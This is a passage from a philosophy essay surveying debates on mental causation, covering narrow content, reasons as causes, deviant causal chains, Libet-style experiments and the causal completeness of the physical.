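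Another of Fodor's tests for causal powers compares things across contexts by considering what each would do in the same surroundings. The woman gets H₂O when she reaches and her twin gets XYZ, but if they swapped planets, the woman would get XYZ and her twin would get H₂O. The difference in what they get therefore doesn't show that their brains have different powers, because both would get the same thing in the same surroundings. According to another abstract on PhilArchive, by Jonathan Barrett (1997), critics complain that this test counts some genuinely explanatory relational properties as causally irrelevant. Being a planet seems to be an example. A planet's duplicate in deep space would follow the same orbit if put in the same place, but astronomers still use the fact that an object is a planet to explain things.

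Even if Fodor is right that psychology needs narrow content, it is difficult to say what narrow content is. One proposal is that the twins share a function that assigns different broad contents in different surroundings. It gives a belief about H₂O to someone who grew up on Earth, and a belief about XYZ to someone who grew up on Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this proposal to the claim that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value". We could define narrow value by saying that each coin would be worth twenty-five cents in any country whose mint produced coins just like it. But no one can buy anything with narrow value, and it isn't clear that a function from surroundings to contents represents anything either.

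The comparison may be unfair, because the twins seem to share more than the two coins do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* discusses Brian Loar's and David Chalmers's accounts of narrow content in terms of conceptual roles and two-dimensional semantics. Roughly, on Chalmers's view, the twins agree about how the world would have to turn out for their beliefs to be true. Both would say that if the drinkable liquid in the lakes turns out to be XYZ, then "water" refers to XYZ. It is hard to describe what they share without using words such as "lake", whose content is also broad.

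In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Andrew Brook and Robert Stainton thought that Fodor later underrated narrow content. They point out that what we think seems to stay with us wherever we are, and that we often seem to know what we think without investigating our surroundings. We can easily imagine using a word without knowing its meaning, but it is harder to imagine having a desire without knowing what we desire. An externalist can explain some of this. If the woman's surroundings help fix both what she believes and what she believes she believes, she can know what she believes without doing chemistry. But Brook and Stainton are right that narrow content isn't just a device for solving the problem of mental causation.

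Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defend narrow content in "Some Content is Narrow", their essay for Heil and Mele's volume. They concede that two obvious defences are difficult. One is to find a sentence such as "she believes that the glass holds water" that is true of a person only if it is also true of every duplicate of her. Twin Earth cases make such sentences hard to find. The other is to show that a scientific psychology can use only narrow content. A more modest argument starts from how well we predict people. If we know that a stranger is thirsty and thinks there is a clear, drinkable liquid in front of her, we can predict, without knowing which planet she comes from, that she will reach for it. Our prediction must rely on something she shares with her Twin Earth duplicate, though an externalist may say that this is only a similarity in how their brains work and not a content.

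Narrow content doesn't depend on a thinker's surroundings, so it would avoid the special problem that such dependence raises. But a Martian with a hydraulic brain might share the twins' narrow content, which suggests that this content isn't identical to any one physical property. Those who accept narrow content therefore still have to choose among the answers to the exclusion problem.

### Different effects for different properties

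Another proposal is that broad content explains something about the woman's behaviour that physiology doesn't. Her reach is both a forward movement of the arm and an attempt to get water. The physical properties of her belief explain why it was that kind of movement, while the belief's content explains why it was an attempt to get *water*. Her twin made the same movement in an attempt to get XYZ. The strategy is the same as in the example of hailing a cab, where the belief and its realizer were responsible for different effects.

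It describes well what we usually want to know. If Bob asks why the woman reached, he isn't asking about the angle of her elbow. Burge thinks successful explanations of this kind should carry more weight than metaphysical doubts about them.

The objection is that an attempt to get water is, by definition, something that a desire for water and a suitable belief bring about. The content seems to make a difference only to what we call the movement, as Gus's quarter makes a difference to whether we say he paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, and says that people already worried about epiphenomenalism will suspect that the physical properties still do all the causing. This is also Fodor's second premise, so a defender of broad content should look for effects that aren't tied to it by definition.

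Some mental states whose content depends on the outside world do seem to affect behaviour. A waiter puts a glass on a table, and a woman sees where it is and picks it up. Her seeing where it is depends on the world outside her, since she can't see where it is if it isn't there. If the waiter had put it further to the left, her brain would have been in a different state and her arm would have moved differently, but she would still have ended up holding the glass. If her brain had been in the same state but a mirror had misled her about where the glass was, her hand would have closed on air. So her seeing where the glass is provides a better explanation of why she got it than the exact state of her brain does, and it isn't true by definition that someone who sees where a glass is will pick it up.

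This helps with a difficulty for Stephen Yablo's defence of broad causes in "Wide Causation" (1997). His later abstracts on PhilArchive explain that mental causes face a threat "from below", from neural states, and another "from within", from intrinsic states such as narrow contents. He had answered the first by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, which rules out neural states with too much detail. But the broad belief seems to contain unnecessary detail too, because the woman would have moved in the same way if the rivers had contained XYZ, so the same requirement seems to rule it out. Yablo replies that broad states needn't be disproportionate to their effects and can be more proportional than their intrinsic rivals.

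When a woman sees a glass on a table and reaches for it, her exact intrinsic state is neither necessary nor sufficient for her getting the glass, whereas seeing where it is fits that effect closely. But if we want to explain why her arm moved through a particular angle, her intrinsic state is enough, and the location of the glass is redundant once we know the state of her brain. Whether a broad cause is proportional therefore depends on which effect we are trying to explain.

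Anthony Newman rejects broad causes on more general grounds. He proposes that a property can't cause an effect if something has it in virtue of another property that is sufficient for that effect, other things being equal. The woman has her belief partly in virtue of her brain state, and the brain state is sufficient for the movement, so on this principle the belief does nothing to move her arm. But the principle also seems to imply that the target's being red did nothing to make Sophie the pigeon peck, since the target was red in virtue of being scarlet. Anyone who agrees with Yablo about the pigeon therefore has a reason to reject Newman's principle.

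A critic of broad causes could instead divide the explanation of how the woman got the glass into two parts. Her brain state explains how her arm moved, and the position of the glass explains why that movement ended with her holding it. Neither part mentions broad content. Timothy Williamson has challenged the idea that we can factor cognition into internal and external components this way. Ralph Wedgwood replied in 2006 that Williamson's arguments give no reason to doubt that cognitive science should mainly study internal processes.

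The critic can give such a two-part explanation each time the woman picks up a glass. But each explanation involves a different brain state and a different position, and none of them explains why she would have succeeded wherever the waiter had put the glass. She would have succeeded because her brain state would have matched the glass's position, which is what we mean when we say that she could see where it was. This is a good reason to use broad states when we explain what people achieve, but not a reason to think that broad states do anything to the muscles beyond what the brain does.

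## Whether explanation by reasons has to be causal

Nearly all these answers assume that if the woman's belief explains her reach, the explanation is causal. If reasons explain in some other way, the exclusion argument may not threaten them, because they never had a causal role for a physical cause to take over. Until the early 1960s, many philosophers thought reasons did explain in another way. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for changing their minds.

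### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson made his case in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). When people act for a reason, he says, they have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. He calls this pair a primary reason. The attitude can be a settled value or a passing urge, and people can have it without thinking the action worth doing, as a man might if he had a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally gave in to it.

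Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks exercise will help, and exercises, but only because he likes the company at the gym. His wish to lose weight gives him a reason to exercise, but it isn't why he does. Davidson argued that for the man to exercise *because* he wants to lose weight, and not just exercise *and* want to lose weight, that reason has to cause his action.

Davidson's opponents had said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and we understand this when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that describing the action this way helps. But a driver who is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal might raise his arm only to wave to a friend. The pattern would still be there, but it would not explain why he raised his arm.

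Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, points out that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival accounts of "because" are. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational*, separates two conclusions one might draw from the argument. The first is that reasons cause the actions they explain. The second is that a reason counts as the one the person acted on because it caused the action. This is a stronger claim, since reasons might always cause actions even if something else determines which of them a person acted on.

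### Trusting the explanations more than the metaphysics

Lynne Rudder Baker and Tyler Burge, both writing in Heil and Mele's volume, started from the success of explanations by reasons. We rely on these explanations whenever we arrange to meet somebody, and they rarely fail. We have much more evidence that beliefs explain behaviour than for any general principle about causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baker concludes that we should give up the completeness of the physical if it conflicts with our explanatory practices. Burge doubted that there was a conflict. He thought philosophers felt one because they pictured a mental cause as giving the body a push in addition to the one from physical causes.

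Baker is right about which claim has more evidence, but that doesn't count against completeness in particular. Kim's argument rests on several premises, and if we are sure that beliefs have effects, we know only that at least one of the others is false. Citing a belief to explain why someone reached for something doesn't show that any neuron fired without a sufficient physical cause.

Kim replied that he had never doubted that mental causation happens, and was asking how it can happen, given what else physicalists believe. Watching Achilles overtake the tortoise doesn't reveal the mistake in Zeno's argument that he can't. Kim's own reductive solution also preserves everyday explanations, so their success gives us no reason to prefer Baker's. Burge's diagnosis is more useful, because it identifies a premise to reject. But if a mental cause doesn't act by pushing, Burge has to explain what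 it does, and much of the work on powers and difference-making is an attempt to explain this.

Jennifer Hornsby's essay in the same volume offers a different reason to think there is no competition. Elsewhere Hornsby gives the example of Anna writing the word "blue". We cite reasons to explain why Anna wrote what she did, while a physiologist explains why certain muscles contracted. A complete description of the muscles and nerves wouldn't mention anybody writing anything. Hornsby thinks explanation by reasons is causal, but that it explains what people do and not the movements of their bodies. According to *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), Davidson conflated the two because he took an action to be a bodily movement with a mental cause.

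The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show that reasons are irrelevant to movements. Anna can't write without moving her fingers, and if she had wanted to write "red", they would have moved differently. We can still ask whether her wanting to write "blue" had anything to do with how they moved.

### Reasons as goals

George Wilson, Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon reopened the question that Davidson seemed to have settled. They hold that when we give someone's reason, we state the goal of the action and need not name a cause. On this view, "she reached because she wanted a drink" means that she reached in order to get one. They differ in how far they deny that reasons are causes. According to Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson doesn't say that reasons are never causes in any sense, because "cause" has different uses. Ginet denies only that reasons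 cause *free* actions.

Ginet, Wilson and Sehon all have to answer Davidson's challenge, which is to say what makes one of a person's reasons the one she acts on. In Capraru's example, Carol and Steve both live in Chicago, so Amelie has two reasons to travel there, but she goes only to see Carol. Ginet says that seeing Carol is her reason because, while she travels, she intends to see Carol by travelling. He thinks this is enough whether or not the intention causes anything. Wilson and Sehon say that her trip is directed at seeing Carol, and that this is a basic fact that can't be reduced to facts about causes.

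Mele replied to Wilson in the last chapter of *Springs of Action*, "An Unsuccessful Brief Against 'Causalism'", and has developed the reply in several papers since. In one of his examples, a man called Al has two reasons to mow his lawn on a particular morning: the time is convenient, and he would like to get back at a neighbour whose mower woke him at dawn. Al mows the lawn for only one of these reasons. Mele asks what makes this true, if not that one reason helped cause the mowing and the other didn't.

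Ginet could answer that Al mows with only one of the two intentions. But people can be wrong about this, as Davidson had noticed. Suppose you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to end his suffering, and you also want him out of the way. You may sincerely intend your act as a mercy and be mistaken about which motive moved you. If a sincere accompanying intention settled the matter, there would be nothing here to be mistaken about. (An AI system's stated reasons may likewise differ from whatever produced its answer.)

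Sehon relies on counterfactuals. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, he thinks we should attribute a goal to someone if the goal is of value to her, if her behaviour is an appropriate way to achieve it, and if she would have behaved differently had the goal required it. The reviewer tests this on Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose Joe would have turned it up even if his wife had been out. That seems to show that he was after the cat. But he may actually have been trying to annoy his wife, and would have turned to the cat only if she hadn't been there to annoy. What Joe would have done depends on his reasons, so it can't by itself fix which reason he acted on. (A causalist who defines causes by counterfactuals has similar trouble with backup causes.)

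Mele also argues that Sehon's account counts too many things as actions. In his example, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder just as he planned. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they will give him back control of his body. Norm's movements fit his plans, and they would have been different if his plans had been, so on Sehon's account he seems to be acting. Mele thinks he isn't, because the Martians are moving him.

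Sehon accepts that Norm is acting. He says that if Norm had been about to pull a trigger, we would hold him responsible for the shot. He compares Norm with Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors give her a device that detects when she is about to move the finger and moves it for her, and Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any others she makes. He seems right about Jane, but a causalist can agree, since her plan causes the movement through the device. Norm's plan also helps to cause his climb, because the Martians act on what they read. So Norm's case shows, if anything, that not every causal route from a plan to a movement is enough for action, rather than that action requires causation.

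Kietzmann finds a better answer to Davidson in two earlier writers, G. E. M. Anscombe and G. H. von Wright. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves. The reason someone acts on is then the one included in this knowledge. The poisoner is a problem for this view, but von Wright adds that the reason must also fit the agent's character and life. If you have been cruel to Charles for years and stand to inherit his house, mercy fits badly as your reason for poisoning him, even if you tell yourself it was why you did it.

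A causalist will object that fit is only our evidence for a reason, as a rash is evidence of measles. Kietzmann replies that Davidson can't easily say this, because in his theory of interpretation we work out why people act by finding the account that makes the best sense of them, without searching for causes. Davidson also thought that there is no more to having a belief than the best interpretation would attribute. If that is true of beliefs, a noncausalist can ask why acting on one reason rather than another should require a fact beyond the interpretation.

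This is the strongest thing noncausalists have said, but if both of Al's reasons fit his character equally well, they have to say that nothing makes it true that he acted on one and not the other. Most people would think there is a fact about which reason he acted on, even if neither he nor his neighbour ever finds out what it is. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* suggests a way to avoid this problem. To explain why Al acted on one reason and not the other, a causalist has to say that it was the stronger motive, and a noncausalist can say that too. But it is hard to understand what makes a motive strong except its tendency to make people act, which sounds like a tendency to cause.

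Capraru doesn't think Davidson's challenge refutes noncausalism, and he offers a different argument. People very often do what they have reason to do. If reasons cause actions, this is unsurprising, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson had called it a fundamental fact about agency that people don't even try to do something unless they think it will promote some objective. That may be part of what we mean by "action", but it wouldn't explain why human bodies so regularly move in ways that serve human purposes, just as the fact that "bachelor" means someone unmarried doesn't explain why a town has so many bachelors.

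The regular match between reasons and actions is good evidence against coincidence, but not against property epiphenomenalism, which also predicts it. If the neural states that realize our reasons cause our movements, our actions will match our reasons whether or not the mental properties of those states make any causal difference.

### The climber and the rope

Causalists also face a difficulty, which Davidson himself raised in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, like the one that made Alice blurt out "chardonnay". Davidson despaired of saying what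 it is for a reason to cause an action in the right way.

Some causal chains deviate outside the body. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the events have to follow the agent's plan, at least roughly, which excludes this case because the gunman didn't plan a stampede. The suggestion doesn't help with the climber, though, because the deviation there occurs between his thought and the movement of his hand. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From*, calls the problem endemic to theories that use a causal connection to define or explain action.

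Mele has a similar case, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets the philosopher so much that his shaking hand knocks it over. According to Markus Schlosser, in all such cases something comes between the reasons and the movement and undermines the agent's control. Many causalists therefore require that an intention set off the movement directly and then guide it. If the rope had snagged on the climber's glove, an intention to let go would have made him adjust his fingers to free it, but his nervousness wouldn't have.

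This is a promising repair, and it is close to what Sehon says. He can also explain that the climber wasn't acting because his hand wouldn't have done something else if getting rid of the weight had required it. Causalists and noncausalists disagree about whether this kind of guidance is causation. On a difference-making theory it clearly is, because changing the goal changes the movement. A noncausalist who accepts Sehon's counterfactuals but denies that goals are causes must mean something stronger by "cause", such as production in Kim's sense.

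McDonnell proposes in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that deviant chains violate Yablo's requirement that causes be proportional to their effects. This might apply to the climber. Any equally alarming thought would have loosened his grip, so his particular desire and belief include more detail than the effect needed. But the requirement still faces Tiehen's objection about the alarm.

The climber example is also a problem for Davidson's later claim that events don't have their effects in virtue of some of their properties. The content of the climber's thought affected his movement by horrifying him. When people let go on purpose, the content of their thoughts affects the movement by making letting go seem worthwhile. The difference is most naturally described as one between two properties of a cause. Davidson could try instead to draw it by listing the events that may come between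 a reason and an action, but he had already given up hope of completing that list.

### Experiments on intentions

Some scientists think they can show that intentions don't cause actions. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked a small group of students to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. The students watched a spot circling a clock face every 2.56 seconds and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. Averaged over many movements, this build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, while the students reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts to act before the person is aware of deciding to.

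Daniel Wegner combined this result with evidence that people misjudge what they have willed. In one study with Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture. Participants who had heard the object's name a few seconds earlier were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there. Wegner inferred that the mind constructs the experience of willing, and that unconscious processes cause our actions.

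The cursor study shows that people can feel they intended something they didn't do. That doesn't show that intentions never cause actions, just as a mirage doesn't show that nobody ever sees water. Mele replies to Libet that the early brain activity may be an urge or preparation for a possible movement, rather than a decision. When the students agreed to take part, well before any readiness potential began, they also decided to flex their fingers.

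Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) explained the build-up differently. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when the activity happens to cross a threshold. If researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, the average will rise gradually beforehand even if nothing was preparing the movement, because they have selected the moments when activity reached the threshold. Schurger's team also interrupted people with a click that told them to move at once. The fastest responses tended to follow activity that was already drifting towards the threshold. If the model is right, the start of the readiness potential isn't the moment when the brain decides, and the gap that Libet measured is little evidence of whether the decision came before awareness.

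Other experiments suggest that intentions are effective. Intentions certainly predict behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.53 in Paschal Sheeran's overview of 422 studies. But a correlation might only mean that people intend to do what they were going to do anyway, so psychologists have also tried giving people new intentions. In a typical study, everyone has the same goal, and some participants are asked to decide in advance when and how they will pursue it. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, gives the example of someone who wants to finish a piece of writing and resolves that whenever she sits down at her computer, she will immediately continue the manuscript.

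Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of d = 0.65, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than roughly 74% of those without a plan. Gollwitzer later gave the average effect as 0.61. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans worked better when they had an "if this happens, then I will do that" format, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

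These experiments are better tests of what intentions do than Libet's, because they change the intention and look for a change in what follows. The advantage of the if-then format suggests that what people plan matters, not only that they spent a few minutes thinking about their goal. Woodward's theory requires this kind of evidence. The evidence also counts against Wegner if he means that forming an intention never makes a difference, but not if he means only that being conscious of the intention makes no difference, since the plans might work just as well once people have stopped thinking about them.

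But forming a plan also changes a person's brain, so these studies, like any other intervention on a mental state, can't distinguish a mental property that has effects from an idle one with the same neural base. Libet's experiment couldn't have done so either. Even if the students had reported their urges a full second before the readiness potential began, each urge would still have had some neural realizer at that moment, and Kim could still have asked what was left for the urge to cause.

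## Where the views part, and what evidence bears on each point

Even if experiments on intentions can't distinguish a mental property that has effects from one that doesn't, some evidence bears on particular premises of the problem. Most of the disagreement comes from three questions: whether a cause has to produce its effect or the effect need only depend on it, whether the physical is complete, and what a property is. The table gives rough answers for each view.

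| View | Must a cause produce its effect? | Is the physical complete? | What is a mental property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No, but a strict law must cover the two events | Yes | A way of describing an event |
| Kim | Yes | Yes | A physical property, or else idle |
| Heil and Robb | Yes, through its powers | Yes | A physical property |
| Shoemaker and Wilson | It must exercise a power | Yes | Some of the powers of its realizer |
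| Yablo | No, but it must fit its effect | Yes, in a weak form | Part of its realizer |
| Jackson and Pettit | To be efficacious, but not to be relevant | Yes | Something that ensures a suitable realizer |
| Loewer | No | Yes | Distinct from the physical but fixed by it |
| Woodward, List and Menzies | No | They can accept it | Something we could change to change behaviour |
| Kroedel's dualist | No | Yes | Nonphysical, and tied to the brain by special laws |
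| Lowe and Gibb | A mind can matter without producing a movement | At most in a weak form | Nonphysical |

### Production and dependence

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that we use "cause" for two different relations, production and counterfactual dependence, which usually but not always go together. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In a second case, Suzy is flying a bombing mission and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but his shot doesn't produce it, because nothing passes from his guns to her bombs. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented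 the bombing.

Hall separates production from dependence because no single relation has every feature we expect of causation. We expect a continuous chain of events to connect a cause with its effect, and we expect a cause of a cause to be a cause. Dependence doesn't guarantee either. Suppose the enemy pilot got up in time only because his alarm clock rang. Without the alarm, Billy would have had nobody to shoot at, and without Billy's shot, the bombing would have failed. If dependence were enough for causation, and causes of causes were always causes, the alarm would be a cause of the bombing of the pilot's own side. Hall thinks production is in some sense the more central notion, but that dependence matters when we explain things and decide what to do. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is only one kind of causal "stuff" and that we talk about it at two levels.

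According to *Kim's Dilemma* (Russo 2016), Barry Loewer and Jaegwon Kim agree that the problem depends on what causation is. If causes produce their effects, two sufficient causes of the woman's reach look like one too many. But if an effect only has to depend on its causes, her reach can depend on both her belief and the neural state that realizes it. Loewer (2007) therefore accepts that mental and neural events overdetermine what we do, and sees no harm in it. Kim (2007) replied that dependence isn't enough for agency. He thought an agent's thoughts must have a "real connectedness" with the movements of her body, such as a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum.

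Kim also objected that people who explain mental causation by counterfactual dependence assert the counterfactuals they need without explaining why they are true. Loewer answered that the fundamental laws and facts of physics make them true. If Kim replied that only fundamental physical facts are then causes, the same reasoning would imply that volcanoes don't cause towns to be buried.

The most awkward fact for Kim concerns muscles. Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that some causes have no physical connection with their effects, and he has pointed out that muscle contraction works by double prevention. When the woman reaches for her glass, this is roughly what happens:

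1. Before any signal arrives, a protein in her muscle called myosin is already under tension, like a drawn bow. It would bind to neighbouring filaments of actin and pull them along, but a third protein, tropomyosin, covers the binding sites.
2. A nerve signal reaches the muscle, which releases calcium.
3. The calcium causes the tropomyosin to move out of the way.
4. The myosin binds to the actin and pulls, and the muscle shortens.

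When a muscle contracts, the nerve signal removes a block, and the energy for the pull is already in the muscle. If agency requires a transfer of energy from the agent's thoughts to her movements, then nobody has ever moved an arm on purpose. Kroedel adds that this point doesn't depend on whether double prevention is a kind of causation, because no such transfer occurs either way.

Her neural state didn't supply the movement's energy any more than her belief did. So if producing a movement means supplying its energy, the neural state didn't produce it and can't exclude the belief as a cause on that basis.

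Russo considers some ways around the problem. One is that minds move bodies by a route that avoids this mechanism. It would then be surprising that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the motor neurons, lose voluntary control of their muscles. Another is that beliefs and desires produce only our *trying* to do things. A desire for cake would then cause a man to try to bake one but wouldn't cause him to bake it, which is odd. This second proposal may not help anyway, since nerve cells also work largely by opening channels through which ions were already poised to flow.

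Kim would do better not to define production by the transfer of energy. A continuous series of events connects the nerve signal to the contraction, since the signal releases the calcium and the calcium shifts the tropomyosin, but no such series connects Billy's shot to the bombing. If a continuous series is enough for production, the nerve signal produces the movement. This lets ordinary bodily causes count as productive, but it weakens the case for exclusion, because it is harder to see why a belief and its realizer couldn't both belong to the same series of events than why two causes couldn't each supply all the energy for a movement.

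Physiologists can show that our bodies don't work as Kim's picture required, but they can't tell us whether only production deserves to be called causation. We also can't expect a finished theory of causation to settle that question soon. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys six families of theory and finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis. It may help to ask what we want the concept for, and one use is assigning responsibility. Someone who cuts a climber's rope supplies none of the energy of his fall, but any court would hold that she caused his death. This suggests that responsibility doesn't require production in Kim's original sense, although responsibility was a large part of why he wanted production.

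If causes must produce their effects, Loewer, Woodward, Kroedel, and List and Menzies have shown only that what we do depends on what we think. If causation requires only dependence, the exclusion principle loses its main support, and we no longer need to identify the mental with the physical to save mental causes. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends the basic thrust of Kim's argument but holds that it depends on a metaphysics of causal powers that Kim doesn't acknowledge. Someone who thinks of causes as differences we could make has no obvious reason to accept that metaphysics.

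### Whether the physical is complete

Completeness is a claim about what happens in the world, so evidence may bear on it. David Papineau's "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001) traces the history of that evidence. Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world, roughly size multiplied by speed, never changes. This quantity has no direction, so a mind could change the direction in which particles in the brain move without altering it. Leibniz objected that momentum, which has a direction, is conserved. But Newton's successors accepted many kinds of force, including some that act at a distance, and had no reason in principle to exclude special forces in living or thinking things. Many physiologists believed in such forces well into the nineteenth century.

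The law of conservation of energy, which Hermann von Helmholtz and others developed in the 1840s, made special vital or mental forces harder to believe in. It didn't rule them out, because such a force could still exist if it followed fixed laws and gave back whatever energy it took. Papineau thinks the detailed physiology of the twentieth century finally persuaded most scientists that no such forces exist. In 1952, for instance, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in a squid by the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane of the nerve fibre.

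The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting argument the no-gap argument. Physicists and physiologists have explained a huge range of events without needing to cite a distinctively mental cause, so minds are unlikely to fill the gaps that remain. The strength of this argument depends on which events they have studied. A dualist can point out that Hodgkin and Huxley had cut their nerve fibre out of the squid, so it wasn't taking part in any decisions. If minds affect only a few cells in a working brain at the moment of choice, most experiments in physiology would have missed the effect. I think this should lower our confidence in completeness a little. But the cells in a working brain are made of the same kinds of molecules as the cells in a dish, and the dualist has to suppose that they behave differently in the conditions that are hardest to test.

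Measurements of energy are weaker evidence than they may seem. In the 1890s Max Rubner found that the heat dogs gave off closely matched the energy from the food they used. But a person at rest gives off about 100 watts, so a measurement accurate to one per cent could miss a watt. A mind that worked by opening channels in a few nerve cells would need far less, because a small trigger can release a lot of stored energy, as it does in muscle.

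Dualists also argue that conservation laws don't rule out dualism even in principle. The laws don't specify what kinds of energy there are, so W. D. Hart could propose that minds have psychic energy that they exchange with the brain. Averill and Keating looked for a conservation law weak enough for scientists to have confirmed but strong enough to rule out souls, and concluded that there wasn't one. For example, there is excellent evidence that a system's energy stays constant if nothing outside acts on it, but that evidence doesn't show whether a soul ever acts on a brain.

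C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might redistribute energy in the brain without adding any. A pendulum's string similarly changes the direction in which the weight moves without changing the weight's total energy. This answers the objection about energy but not Leibniz's objection about momentum. When the string pulls on the weight, the support takes the opposite pull, but a soul seems to have nothing that could recoil.

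E. J. Lowe and S. C. Gibb describe minds that neither add energy nor redistribute it. In Lowe's model, the causes of the woman's reach, traced back through her brain, form a tree of neural events whose branches spread out and mix with the causes of her other movements. Each event has a neural cause, but Lowe thinks nothing in the tree explains why so many separate events came together in a movement of just the kind she wanted. In his view, her decision explains this without exerting force on any neuron.

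A physicalist will answer that evolution and learning have organised the agent's brain so that such events come together, and that her decision has a neural realizer in the causal tree. Lowe's model would be hard to test against this answer, because in the model too, every neuron fires exactly when physiology leads us to expect.

On Gibb's double prevention account, the woman's decision blocks something in her brain that would otherwise have stopped the neural process that leads to her reaching. Gibb doesn't count what removes an obstacle as a cause of what follows. So on her account all the causes of the movement are physical, although the woman wouldn't have reached if she hadn't decided to. The philosopher Kim Davies worried in 2016 that this commits Gibb to a kind of pre-established harmony. Every time a decision makes a difference, there has to be a suitable obstacle for it to remove,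 and it isn't obvious what would ensure this.

Another difficulty is that the obstacle also has physical causes. If they had been sufficient for the obstacle to stop the reach, it would have done so. So Gibb seems to need cases in which physical causes leave open whether an obstacle will act, and the decision settles whether it does. Such cases are strictly consistent with completeness, which concerns only the physical effects that occur. But physiologists' evidence that things happen only when physical causes are sufficient is also evidence that things do happen when the usual physical causes are present. Gibb's model is therefore easier to test than Lowe's, which seems to me a point in its favour.

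Dualists who believe in souls also face the pairing problem: they must explain why, of two souls exactly alike, one moves Alice's body and the other moves Bob's. If two identical guns go off at once, we can tell which shot killed which man from where the guns were, but souls have no location. A dualist could say that each soul has the power to move one particular body, but that would be like a key that opens one lock and not another exactly like it, and nobody has found such a key. The problem doesn't arise for dualists who believe only in nonphysical properties, because a person's mental properties belong to the same person as her neural ones.

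A brain event would count against completeness if physical causes didn't account for it and it varied with what the person had decided. Suppose researchers could measure everything known to affect a certain neuron and predict how often it would fire. If it fired more often than predicted whenever people chose to move, and other laboratories repeated the result and could find no further physical influence, completeness would be in doubt. A single unexplained firing wouldn't be enough, because researchers could reasonably attribute it to an unmeasured input. This test is well beyond current methods, because nobody can record every input to a neuron in a person who is making a choice.

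Some physicists, including Henry Stapp, argue that quantum physics already leaves gaps that minds fill. But if events in the brain occur exactly as often as physics says they should, the probabilistic version of completeness still holds. To violate it, minds would have to change those frequencies, which is what the researchers in our example would look for.

If we called whatever we found "physical", no result could count against completeness. Russo (2013), in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, avoids this by following Papineau in using "physical" to mean "non-mental", so a basic mental force would refute completeness even if physicists accepted it. Russo also distinguishes completeness from the stronger principle that only physical things can be sufficient causes of physical effects. The no-gap argument doesn't establish this principle, because a physiologist who never needs to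 mention a nonphysical cause hasn't shown that there are none.

If completeness were false in the way the test describes, dualists could say that minds affect bodies without overdetermining anything, and Kim's argument for reduction would lose a premise. Robin Hendry thinks chemistry gives signs of wholes influencing their parts, but this would support a causal role for beliefs only if something similar happened in brains. If completeness is true, Baker cannot solve the problem by giving it up, and dualists have to choose between overdetermination, epiphenomenalism and a model like Lowe's.

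### What a property is

Davidson, Kim and Heil could agree about every neuron in the woman's brain and still disagree about whether her belief moved her arm in virtue of being a belief. An experiment with a scale would not refute Davidson's denial that causes act in virtue of properties. If we put red and green fruit of the same weight on the scale, we would naturally say we were testing two properties, color and weight. Davidson could say instead that the result only shows which words to use in a law about scales, and no pointer reading could decide between these descriptions.

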